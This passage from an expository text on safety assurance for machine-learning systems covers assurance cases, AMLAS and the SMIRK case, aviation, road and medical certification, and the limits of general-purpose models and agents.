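| 1. The car has to brake for a person at most once in 1,000 km. | Driving records from the same streets |
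| 2. The detector dangerously misses at most one in 1,000 of these people. | Test drives and recorded scenes |
| 3. When the detector misses someone, the radar stops the car at least 99 times in 100. | Staged tests with dummies |
| 4. The car drives only in the stated conditions. | Tests of its light, rain and location checks |
| 5. Neither the software nor the streets have changed in a way that matters since the tests. | Version records and monitoring |

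The argument is that in 100 million kilometres, the car has to brake for at most 100,000 people, the detector misses at most 100 of them, and the radar fails to stop the car for at most one of those 100. Claims 4 and 5 are assumptions that make the other figures apply to the car in use.

Splitting up the main claim does not create evidence. By the 3/n rule, claim 3 needs about 300 misses, with the radar stopping the car every time. If the detector misses someone once in a million kilometres, collecting 300 misses on the road takes 300 million kilometres, the same distance needed to test the main claim directly. The manufacturer saves time only by staging the misses on a test track, and the staged misses must resemble real ones.

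A reviewer might raise three defeaters:

- Nearly everyone in the tests for claim 2 was an adult in full view. This undercuts the claim, and the manufacturer can answer by testing separately with children and with people half hidden by vans.
- Road recordings show that the radar missed 20 of 100 people whom the detector had also missed. This rebuts claim 3, and no extra argument can answer it. At that rate the car would injure 20 people per 100 million kilometres, so the manufacturer has to improve the car or claim less.
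- Developers retrained the detector after the tests, which contradicts claim 5. The manufacturer can keep the old version in service until the new one has passed the same tests.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers should reason more strictly than they do in most existing assurance cases. Their main rule is that argument steps should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are true. Many cases contain inductive steps, in which the smaller claims only make the larger one plausible.

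A team might argue that a detector works in sunshine, at dusk and in rain, and therefore works throughout its operating domain. This step is inductive. It becomes deductive if the team adds the claim that these conditions and their combinations make up the whole domain, but the team then needs evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a placeholder claim that something is missing until the team has that evidence. Deductive steps are useful because they put all the doubt in the claims, where a reviewer can find it.

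Evidence must also distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of this for evidence e and claim c is

( P(e | c) − P(e | not c) ) / ( P(e | c) + P(e | not c) )

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a safe detector has a 99% chance of passing an ordinary test, and one that often misses half-hidden children has a 95% chance, because the test contains few such children. Passing then has a weight of only 0.02. If a special test with many half-hidden children lowers the chances to 90% and 5%, passing it has a weight of 0.89. Bloomfield and Rushby rarely recommend calculating such numbers, and think rough ratings such as low, medium and high are enough to expose weak evidence.

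They also want engineers to search for defeaters and record each one with its answer, much as they already log hazards. Some doubts will remain, but somebody must have examined and accepted them. A separate team can write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

### Confidence in the whole case

All five claims in the small case have to be true. If each has a 95% probability of being true, and the doubts about them are independent, the probability that all five are true is

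0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If an assurance case depends on five claims, each with 95% confidence, confidence in the whole case is 77%, not the 95% a reader may expect. With 20 such claims, it is 36%. For 95% confidence in the whole case, each of five claims needs about 99%, and each of 20 needs about 99.7%.

The doubts may not be independent. Claims 2 and 3 could both be false because half-hidden children are hard for both the camera and the radar to detect. With 5% doubt about each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, however the doubts are related, so confidence that all five are true is at least 75%. It cannot exceed 95%, the confidence in any single claim.

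A confidence of 77% means there is a 23% chance that the stated limit on injuries is wrong, not a 23% chance of an accident. The calculation does not show how far wrong the limit could be. If the true rate were 20 injuries per 100 million kilometres whenever the limit is wrong, the manufacturer should expect about five injuries over that distance on average, rather than one.

Engineers can often be more confident in a weaker claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a team is 90% confident that a system meets SIL 3, a demanding safety integrity level. With further modelling and assumptions, the same team might be 99% confident that the system is better than SIL 2.

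More elaborate calculations have a poor record. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a case and found that all of them could give implausible results. Multiplication avoids some of these problems if all the steps are deductive and the claims are independent, but the 95% for each claim is still usually somebody's judgement.

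### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance 2.0 provides rules for any kind of system. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, sets out the evidence developers need for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a stop-sign detector as an example.

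| Stage | What developers must deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's role, its surroundings and its share of the system's safety requirements | Find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, with reasons why they are sufficient | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
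| 3. Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, in separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Remove German signs that do not exist in Britain, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | A trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Choose the model with the best balance of missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results on unused data, with formal proofs where feasible | Find how much fog the model tolerates |
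| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, tests in the complete system and plans for monitoring | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

For each stage, AMLAS provides a template that developers fill in to produce one part of the argument. They often have to return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more data after a failed verification test.

The second stage needs care because it turns a safety requirement into a score. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes in one number, so developers have to show that 0.90 is enough to meet all the original requirements. If the 95% in the first stage is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it and still miss one sign in 20 completely.

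### A published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They published the software and its assurance case, which consists of 34 items, such as requirements, datasets, test results and arguments. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not developed it.

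SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a person, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects implausible results, such as pedestrians in mid-air. In the small case above, the radar could trigger braking on its own, but SMIRK normally brakes only if all the checks pass. Each check can therefore prevent a false alarm but can also block a necessary stop.

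The researchers chose very easy conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line. They identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that wasn't a pedestrian. Among other targets, the detector had to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and raise false alarms on no more than 0.1% of images.

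The detector easily met the first target but not the second. On the internal test data, it raised false alarms on 0.42% of images within 80 metres. Adding the check for unfamiliar images reduced this to 0.012%. On separate verification data, with simulated people and objects that the developers had not used in training, the check reduced the rate from 0.21% to 0.015%.

However, the check also raised the number of missed pedestrians across all distances in the internal test from 191 to 212, out of about 135,000. Partly visible pedestrians accounted for 185 of the 212 misses, although they appeared in just 0.6% of the images with pedestrians. SMIRK detected 76% of these partly visible pedestrians, far below the required average of 93%. Borg and colleagues mention this exception but still treat the results as support for their robustness requirements. A reviewer could raise the exception as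 a rebutting defeater, since one of those requirements covers every situation in the operating domain.

The evidence also has limits that better scores would not remove. The tests for false alarms used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, and Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data are especially weak for such negative examples. They also state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their work shows that outsiders can carry out AMLAS from start to finish, and that even a very simple setting leads to a large assurance case.

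### From test results to the claim

For learned components, the weakest step is usually the inference from test results to the claim about use. In driving, for example, a test measures the failure rate on a set of images, but the claim is about the failure rate on the road. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call the lack of knowledge about this difference an assurance gap. Adding test images reduces the statistical uncertainty but does not show that the images represent the road or that the test measures the right property.

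Burton and Herd recommend asking separately whether the context is valid, whether the evidence is sound, and whether the conclusion follows from it. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images raises doubts on each point:

- The context is uncertain because nobody can say exactly which images count as unfamiliar.
- The evidence is limited because the check rejected every simple shape in the tests but may not reject a statue or a scarecrow.
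- The conclusion may not follow, because many dangerous mistakes may involve familiar images.

The suggested remedies are for developers to test specifically for rare cases, restrict the operating domain, or require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. The last option reduces the need to define a pedestrian, but a car that treats all obstacles alike may also brake for a plastic bag.

### Cases written to persuade

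On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report.

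Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, did not stop the customer from accepting the case. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong.

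Nancy Leveson, whose method starts from the states a system must never enter, made a more general objection in 2011: people who have to argue that a system is safe tend toward confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and overlooking or explaining away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting early enough to change the design.

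Assurance 2.0 answers this objection with a search for defeaters and with countercases. These should help, because they make finding fault somebody's job. But the Nimrod's hazard records showed many unresolved dangers, and the project had an outside adviser. Recording doubts is useful only if somebody with enough time and independence investigates them and can refuse approval until the doubts are resolved.

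Leveson also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Bloomfield and Rushby say that safety cases have served traditional safety-critical systems well, but this is the judgement of people who work with safety cases. Accident records cannot easily settle the question. For example, Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but the industry changed its equipment and management at the same time. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS is still being evaluated through case studies of whether the method is practical and produces a clear case. These studies will not show whether it prevents accidents.

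Developers have to combine their evidence somehow, and writing the argument down as an assurance case lets outsiders find the gaps. For example, Borg and colleagues published the figures for the SMIRK case, so readers can find its weakness with partly visible people.

### Keeping a case up to date

Recent work treats the assurance case as something to maintain for as long as the system is in use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for the US Department of Defense in which developers prepare for assurance, establish it and then maintain it. The main claim in the assurance case is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. Developers must plan from the start how they will recheck this claim after updates or changes in use.

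The framework also combines reviews that separate offices now carry out. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanics and a security team may approve its software without either checking whether manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. A single case makes this gap easier to notice. However, Kapusta and colleagues leave the choice of risk assessment methods to developers. One aim of the framework is also faster deployment, which gives the people who write a case another reason to find it convincing.

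*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable safety case templates for systems that include generative AI. Conventional safety cases assume a fixed design and known ways to fail, but developers discover some abilities of these systems only after training. A model's supplier may also change it without telling the company that built a product on it. One type of argument in the paper is comparative, and is used to claim that a system is no more dangerous than the one it replaces. This helps where no correct answer exists to test against, but the old system may never have been shown to be safe.

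Templates save work and make omissions easier to spot, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with software that evaluates bids for government contracts, so the approach still needs testing on systems that can injure people.

Experience in use can also change the list of hazards. Paterson and colleagues describe developers who had applied AMLAS to an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. In use, the tool sometimes classified a sample correctly as cancer but marked too little of the diseased tissue. The original analysis had not included this hazard, so they had to return to the first stage.

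In the small case for the pedestrian detector, the operator could monitor claim 1 by counting how often its cars brake for people. If they brake twice per 1,000 kilometres instead of once, the case supports only an injury limit twice as high, and the operator has to restrict the service or strengthen another claim. Claim 2 is much harder to monitor, because a car does not record a person all its sensors missed. The operator may learn of such a miss only from a witness or a crash.

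## Certification in aviation, road transport and medicine

Developers gather the evidence about a learned system, but someone else usually decides whether it is enough. Aviation authorities decide before a product flies, and medical regulators decide before a product goes on sale, though often on limited evidence. American road regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong.

### Assurance levels in aviation

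Aviation authorities require more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm. They give each piece of software a design assurance level, or DAL. At level A a failure could destroy the aircraft, at B it would be hazardous, at C major and at D minor, and at E it would have no effect on safety.

For airliners, regulators want failures that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For software, they accept a development process whose strictness matches the severity of a possible failure, such as the one in DO-178C. They do not expect anyone to demonstrate the failure rate by testing, which Butler and Finelli showed to be infeasible. The DO-178C process cannot be applied unchanged to a neural network because nobody can trace the network's parameters to requirements, so regulators need another basis for approval.

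The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are approaching the certification of airborne machine learning from opposite directions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe EASA as writing general guidance first and approving products afterwards, and the FAA as starting from individual products. All three work for manufacturers, which would benefit from a single process that both authorities accept.

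### EASA's levels 0 to 3

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people hand over to it. EASA (2026) describes four levels, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the agency's latest concept paper, explains their subdivisions.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with it |
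| 1 | Improves what the person perceives (1A) or helps them choose (1B) | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Decides and acts automatically, to help with the person's goal (2A) or as a teammate with a shared goal (2B) | Oversees it and can override it |
| 3 | Acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted (3A), or takes no part (3B) |

These levels measure how much authority a system has. A camera system that only advises a pilot during landing is at level 1, even though wrong advice in fog could cause a crash. EASA therefore separately assesses the harm a failure could cause, and scales its requirements to both the level and that harm.

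### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Learning assurance is EASA's substitute for tracing code to requirements. It consists of planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the trained component performs as required and copes with new inputs. Learning assurance joins a second V to the V of conventional development, which makes a W:

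1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those for the aircraft, and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label data, check that the data are accurate and cover the domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the model on the ground and record each step, so that an auditor can find out how any version came about.
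4. They test the trained model on independent data, which completes the first V.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test it in the complete system against the original requirements, which completes the second V.

One of EASA's objectives asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than in its tests. The simplest such limit, a standard statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality, applies to n independent test cases:

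true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance of an unrepresentative sample. With 10,000 test images and δ = 5%, a measured error of 1% supports a limit of about 2.2%. Reducing the added margin to 0.1 percentage points takes 1.5 million images. The formula also assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as those the aircraft will meet.

That assumption makes the operational design domain especially important. According to the blogger's summary, EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability, meaning that a developer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred within the declared conditions. This is a weak substitute, since the Uber car in Tempe was within its declared conditions when it killed a woman. Defining the domain is also hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems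 in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA's framework depends on such definitions but gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper proposes a table format and a process for filling it in.

EASA first developed the W-shaped process in a joint report with Daedalean, a Swiss company that later applied for certification of its own product. A regulator can hardly write rules for a new technology without help from the people who build it, but in this case the applicant helped shape the requirements its product would have to meet. EASA later managed a two-year research project, carried out by an Airbus subsidiary and two partners, to find concrete methods for meeting the objectives.

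Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept only components trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. The agency also does not relax its requirements for a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system.

### Europe's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed its first formal rules on AI, in NPA 2025-07. They set general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people (level 1) or cooperate with them (level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, but the agency had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal still has to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Until then, applicants work under special conditions that EASA bases on its concept papers, which are guidance and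 not law.

EASA (2026) published the newest of these papers, the proposed Issue 3, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds level 3, symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect, so assurance has to cover the scenarios in which the system was trained.

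At level 3, there may be nobody on board or on the ground to notice a mistake. The blogger's summary describes two replacements for this human monitoring. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system monitors in place of a person. This separate system is similar to a runtime monitor and has the same weakness, because it can only react to what it detects.

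### The FAA and the joint standard

Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA keeps existing procedures wherever they work and settles new questions one project at a time, through documents called issue papers. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service, and concentrates on learned AI.

Its best-known case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed too much computing power. Collins chose a function at level D so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the evidence. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, the data and the training. The two agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations.

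The agreement settles a method but does not approve a finished product. It also concerns an easy case, because the older algorithm gives a correct answer for any input and engineers can check the network against it. They have no such reference for perception tasks.

An international committee is writing a standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, that both authorities could accept. It follows the W-shape, and its first edition, scheduled for mid-2026, covers only levels C and D. The committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on what to require at levels A and B.

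The FAA's more basic reservation is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and covers too little about the finished one. The agency wants measurements of the model that will fly, including its precision, its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Both kinds of evidence are necessary, because a careful process can still produce a poor model, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with identically trained networks, and measurements cover only the conditions tested.

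### The traffic detector that was nearly certified

Daedalean's PilotEye is the product most likely to test these ideas. Its cameras film the sky around a light aircraft, and neural networks detect other aircraft, birds and parachutes and alert the pilot. It backs up existing equipment, which detects only aircraft that transmit their position. AIN (2025) gives its criticality as level C, so its failure would reduce safety margins but should not by itself cause a crash.

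The expected approval date for Daedalean's PilotEye has slipped repeatedly. The developers aimed for 2023, according to *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023). *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) gives early 2025, and AIN gives the end of 2025. In October 2025, AOPA, the American pilots' association, reported in *Daedalean PilotEye* that the system had passed two of four audits and that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

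PilotEye probably still has no approval. Destinus (2026), a defence company that bought Daedalean in January 2026, calls Daedalean's technology "certified" in its press release but names no certificate, date or authority. In its September 2026 overview, EASA says the industry is exploring AI that helps aircrew, and mentions no approved product. The sale may slow the project further, because Daedalean's former chief executive now runs military programmes at Destinus.

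Approval would show that authorities can accept learned perception as an aid to a pilot who still looks out of the window, not that they accept it as a replacement. Daedalean stresses that its networks do not change in flight and always give the same output for the same input. This makes faults easier to reproduce, but because no two camera images are identical, it gives little assurance about how a network will handle the next image.

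### Standards for cars

Car makers have several standards to follow, but these set few numerical limits. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It connects ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, with ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. Developers start from the vehicle's safety requirements, derive requirements for the AI component, specify the data, test the result, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. They also have to watch for new problems in service. The document does not state how many pedestrians a detector may miss, so the developer has to propose a figure and justify it.

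UL 4600, first published in April 2020, calls for a complete safety case for an automated vehicle, including its maintenance and its interaction with the public. Much of the standard lists topics that the case must address or justify omitting, which helps prevent accidental omissions. An independent assessor reviews the case, and the company must track indicators that would show when one of the case's assumptions has failed on the road. The standard is voluntary. Here too, the company chooses the acceptable level of risk, so a thorough case can still support a target that outsiders would reject.

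### Approval in Europe, recall in America

Europe, Japan and many other countries approve a car model before it goes on sale, under rules they agree at the United Nations. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that drive on motorways while the person behind the wheel does something else. It requires the system to avoid every collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid, and its guidance uses a model of that driver to determine which collisions are avoidable. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to see the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at 0.774 times the force of gravity. At 60 km/h, the model driver's car travels 19 metres before the brakes engage.

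An authority can therefore test a car against a human standard in simulation or on a track, one scenario at a time, before the car carries anyone. But the calculation starts when the other car is already in view, so it cannot measure how often the automated car will fail to detect the other car.

The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in June 2026. Its drafts combine an audit of the company's safety management, a safety case, physical tests and monitoring in service. The European Union's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles include one of the few numerical limits in this field, an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show from driving alone that it meets this limit.

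The United States does not approve cars before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, which cover features such as brakes and crash protection but not whether software can recognise a pedestrian. The regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports, investigates, and can force a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Some states require permits for driverless cars, and California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the company's accident in San Francisco. The American system let Waymo build up a record that everyone can learn from, but it exposed other road users to the risk that the cars would prove unsafe.

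### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Nearly all went through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A program that marks suspected pneumonia can qualify by performing about as well as an earlier program with the same purpose. The manufacturer does not have to show that patients do better with either program. The earlier program may itself have been cleared by comparison with a third.

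*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 medical AI devices. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use stored images or records from past patients. Ninety-three summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site, a serious gap given how badly Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did at other hospitals. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries contain, but a hospital choosing a product cannot see it.

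Later work suggests modest improvement at best. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorised devices and found none for 226 of them. Only 22 had a randomized trial. The lack of a trial does not make a device dangerous, and a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber may not need one. A trial is more important for a program that affects which patients a doctor examines first, because its effect depends on what the doctor does with the output.

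The FDA can ask for more evidence when nobody will check a system's result. In 2018 it authorised the system that screens diabetic patients for eye disease without a specialist, based on the trial with 900 patients. The targets, set in advance, required the system to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. Missing either target would have been a clear failure, whereas failure is rarely so clear when a device is judged by its resemblance to an earlier product.

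American law exempts from review certain programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice. Programs that analyse medical images are not exempt. The exemption relies on doctors actually making that check, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that busy doctors will.

Updates are a particular problem for devices that use machine learning, because a significant change normally requires a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, the manufacturer asks for permission in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. For example, if a company wants to extend its X-ray program to a new make of scanner, the plan could name the extra training data, the test images and a minimum AUC on both the old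 scanners and the new one. The company can release the retrained version without asking again if it passes; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

This provides better evidence after an update than a blanket approval would, because every version has to pass a test that the FDA has seen. The test still has to be able to detect a decline in performance for any group of patients, which an average AUC may hide.

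### Functional safety and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, applies across industries and relates AI to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-critical control systems. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure the first class with existing standards. They cannot fully assure the second this way, but they can identify the properties it needs and add measures to achieve them. For the third, no known set of measures is enough. The report separately classifies how a product uses the technology, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on safety.

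A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes falls under the most demanding kind of use and belongs in the second class at best. Engineers can improve its classification by changing the design, for instance by moving the safety function to a separate radar. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, along with guidance and worked examples.

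The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets legal requirements for high-risk AI. Such systems must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias. A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

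The Act applies to aircraft and cars through the existing laws for those sectors, not directly. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal to bring the Act's requirements into aviation. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the authority in each sector to decide how accurate a system must be.

### Who has to prove what

| Sector | What somebody must show | When | Usual evidence |
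|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The manufacturer shows that the system meets its requirements, with rigour that matches the harm from a failure | Before use, and again after significant changes | Audits of the process, records of data and training, independent tests, safety assessment |
| Cars under UN rules | The manufacturer shows that the car avoids collisions a careful driver would avoid | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Audits, safety documents, simulation, track and road tests |
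| Cars in the United States | The manufacturer declares that the car meets federal standards; the regulator has to show a defect to force a recall | Mostly after deployment | Crash reports, investigations, voluntary safety cases |
| Medical devices in the United States | The manufacturer shows that the device is equivalent to an earlier one or, for a new type, that it is safe and effective | Before sale, with some later changes agreed in advance | Mostly tests on stored images and records, sometimes trials |

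In aviation and medicine, a company cannot sell a product without the required evidence. On American roads, a lack of evidence usually does not stop a company until there has been a crash. Far more people die on the roads than in aircraft, so danger alone does not explain the difference. Much of it is historical, as airlines have long needed government approval, while American car makers have certified their own products since the 1960s.

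### Existing failure targets or better than a human?

Authorities also differ on how safe a learned system has to be. EASA holds that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so a learned component must meet the same safety objectives as the equipment around it. Road law tends to use human drivers as the benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

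At an average of 25 mph, the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is about 270 times stricter. The real difference is larger because the aviation target covers a single failure condition in an aircraft, while the road figure covers all deaths in a car.

Some argue that driverless cars should be accepted once they are safer than human drivers, because people will die while a stricter standard is being met. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars covered 1% of the mileage at half the human death rate, they would prevent around 200 deaths a year. Keeping them off the road for missing an aviation target would not prevent those deaths, because people would make the same journeys with human drivers. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, compared introducing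 cars that are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios, waiting led to many more deaths, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The result depends on early use helping the cars to improve and on a bad accident not turning the public against them.

Defenders of strict targets can accept this arithmetic and still object to the criterion, because an average can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers kill 100 pedestrians, two of them in wheelchairs, and driverless cars over the same distance would kill 50, four of them in wheelchairs. Total deaths would halve, but the risk to wheelchair users would double without their consent. A regulator could apply the human benchmark to each group separately, but collecting the evidence would take much longer. If wheelchair users account for one death in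 50, a record without deaths would have to cover 50 times the mileage to show that they are no worse off, or nearly 14 billion miles instead of 275 million.

A good average also gives a company no reason to fix a particular hazard. A fleet could be much safer on average than human drivers and still include a taxi that moves off with a person underneath it. Engineers know how to prevent that, and a strict target for each hazard requires them to do it. Koopman and the lawyer William Widen argued similarly in 2024 that a safe automated vehicle must reduce total harm without shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving in a way that would count as negligent in a person.

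The right safety benchmark depends largely on what the learned component replaces. A neural network that takes over from conventional flight software replaces something that already meets the strict standard, so judging it against a human would lower safety. A pedestrian detector replaces a driver's eyes, for which no such standard ever existed, so the human benchmark is more reasonable for the car as a whole. This holds provided that regulators apply the benchmark to each foreseeable scenario, as UN Regulation 157 tries to do, and keep strict targets for brakes, monitors and everything else that engineers can assure conventionally. Manufacturers must still prove that the car meets the benchmark, which for deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

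EASA may be moving a little towards the other side. According to the blogger's summary, Issue 3 proposes a credit for "net safety benefit". An AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its failures would otherwise require. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and a special board would judge each claim. A system like the one that pulls unconscious F-16 pilots out of a dive has an obvious case for the credit. But the benefit is an estimate, and a developer who overestimates it would end up with less assurance than the system's failures require.

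## General-purpose models in safety-critical roles

A pedestrian detector does one job, and even that job is hard to specify, test and certify. A general-purpose model is a large network that its developer trains on vast amounts of text, images or other data and customers use for many jobs. Language models already suggest diagnoses to doctors. An agent is a language model that repeatedly observes a situation, picks an action and carries it out with software tools. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. One such model could follow the instruction "stop behind the white van", watch for people on the way and steer the car.

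### Task, conditions and version

The working definition of trustworthiness requires a stated task, stated conditions and current evidence, all of which are harder to provide for general-purpose models. The developer of a language model does not know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or to suggest insulin doses, so the company that builds the product has to specify the task. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about this kind of work. One of them, a consultant on underwater robots, had a customer who wanted to start a whole autonomous operation at the press of a button. The consultant responded by breaking the project into 250 parts that engineers could test.

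The operating conditions are just as open-ended, because a language model accepts any text and an agent also reads web pages and emails written by strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in those pages or emails, a technique called prompt injection.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) traces further problems with agents to the loop in which they act. Errors can accumulate from one step to the next, and some actions are irreversible. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37%. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better, but some mistakes, such as cutting the power to a hospital, can cause harm that it can't undo.

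Outputs also vary between runs, because a language model usually picks each word at random according to calculated probabilities. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a data analysis test correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Its accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong, to 91%, if it has the same chance on every question (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). Taking the majority answer from several attempts helps a lot if the chance is the same on every question, but not at all if the model is always right or always wrong on each one.

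Models seem to perform consistently on some tasks and inconsistently on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research nonprofit METR, gives an example from tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

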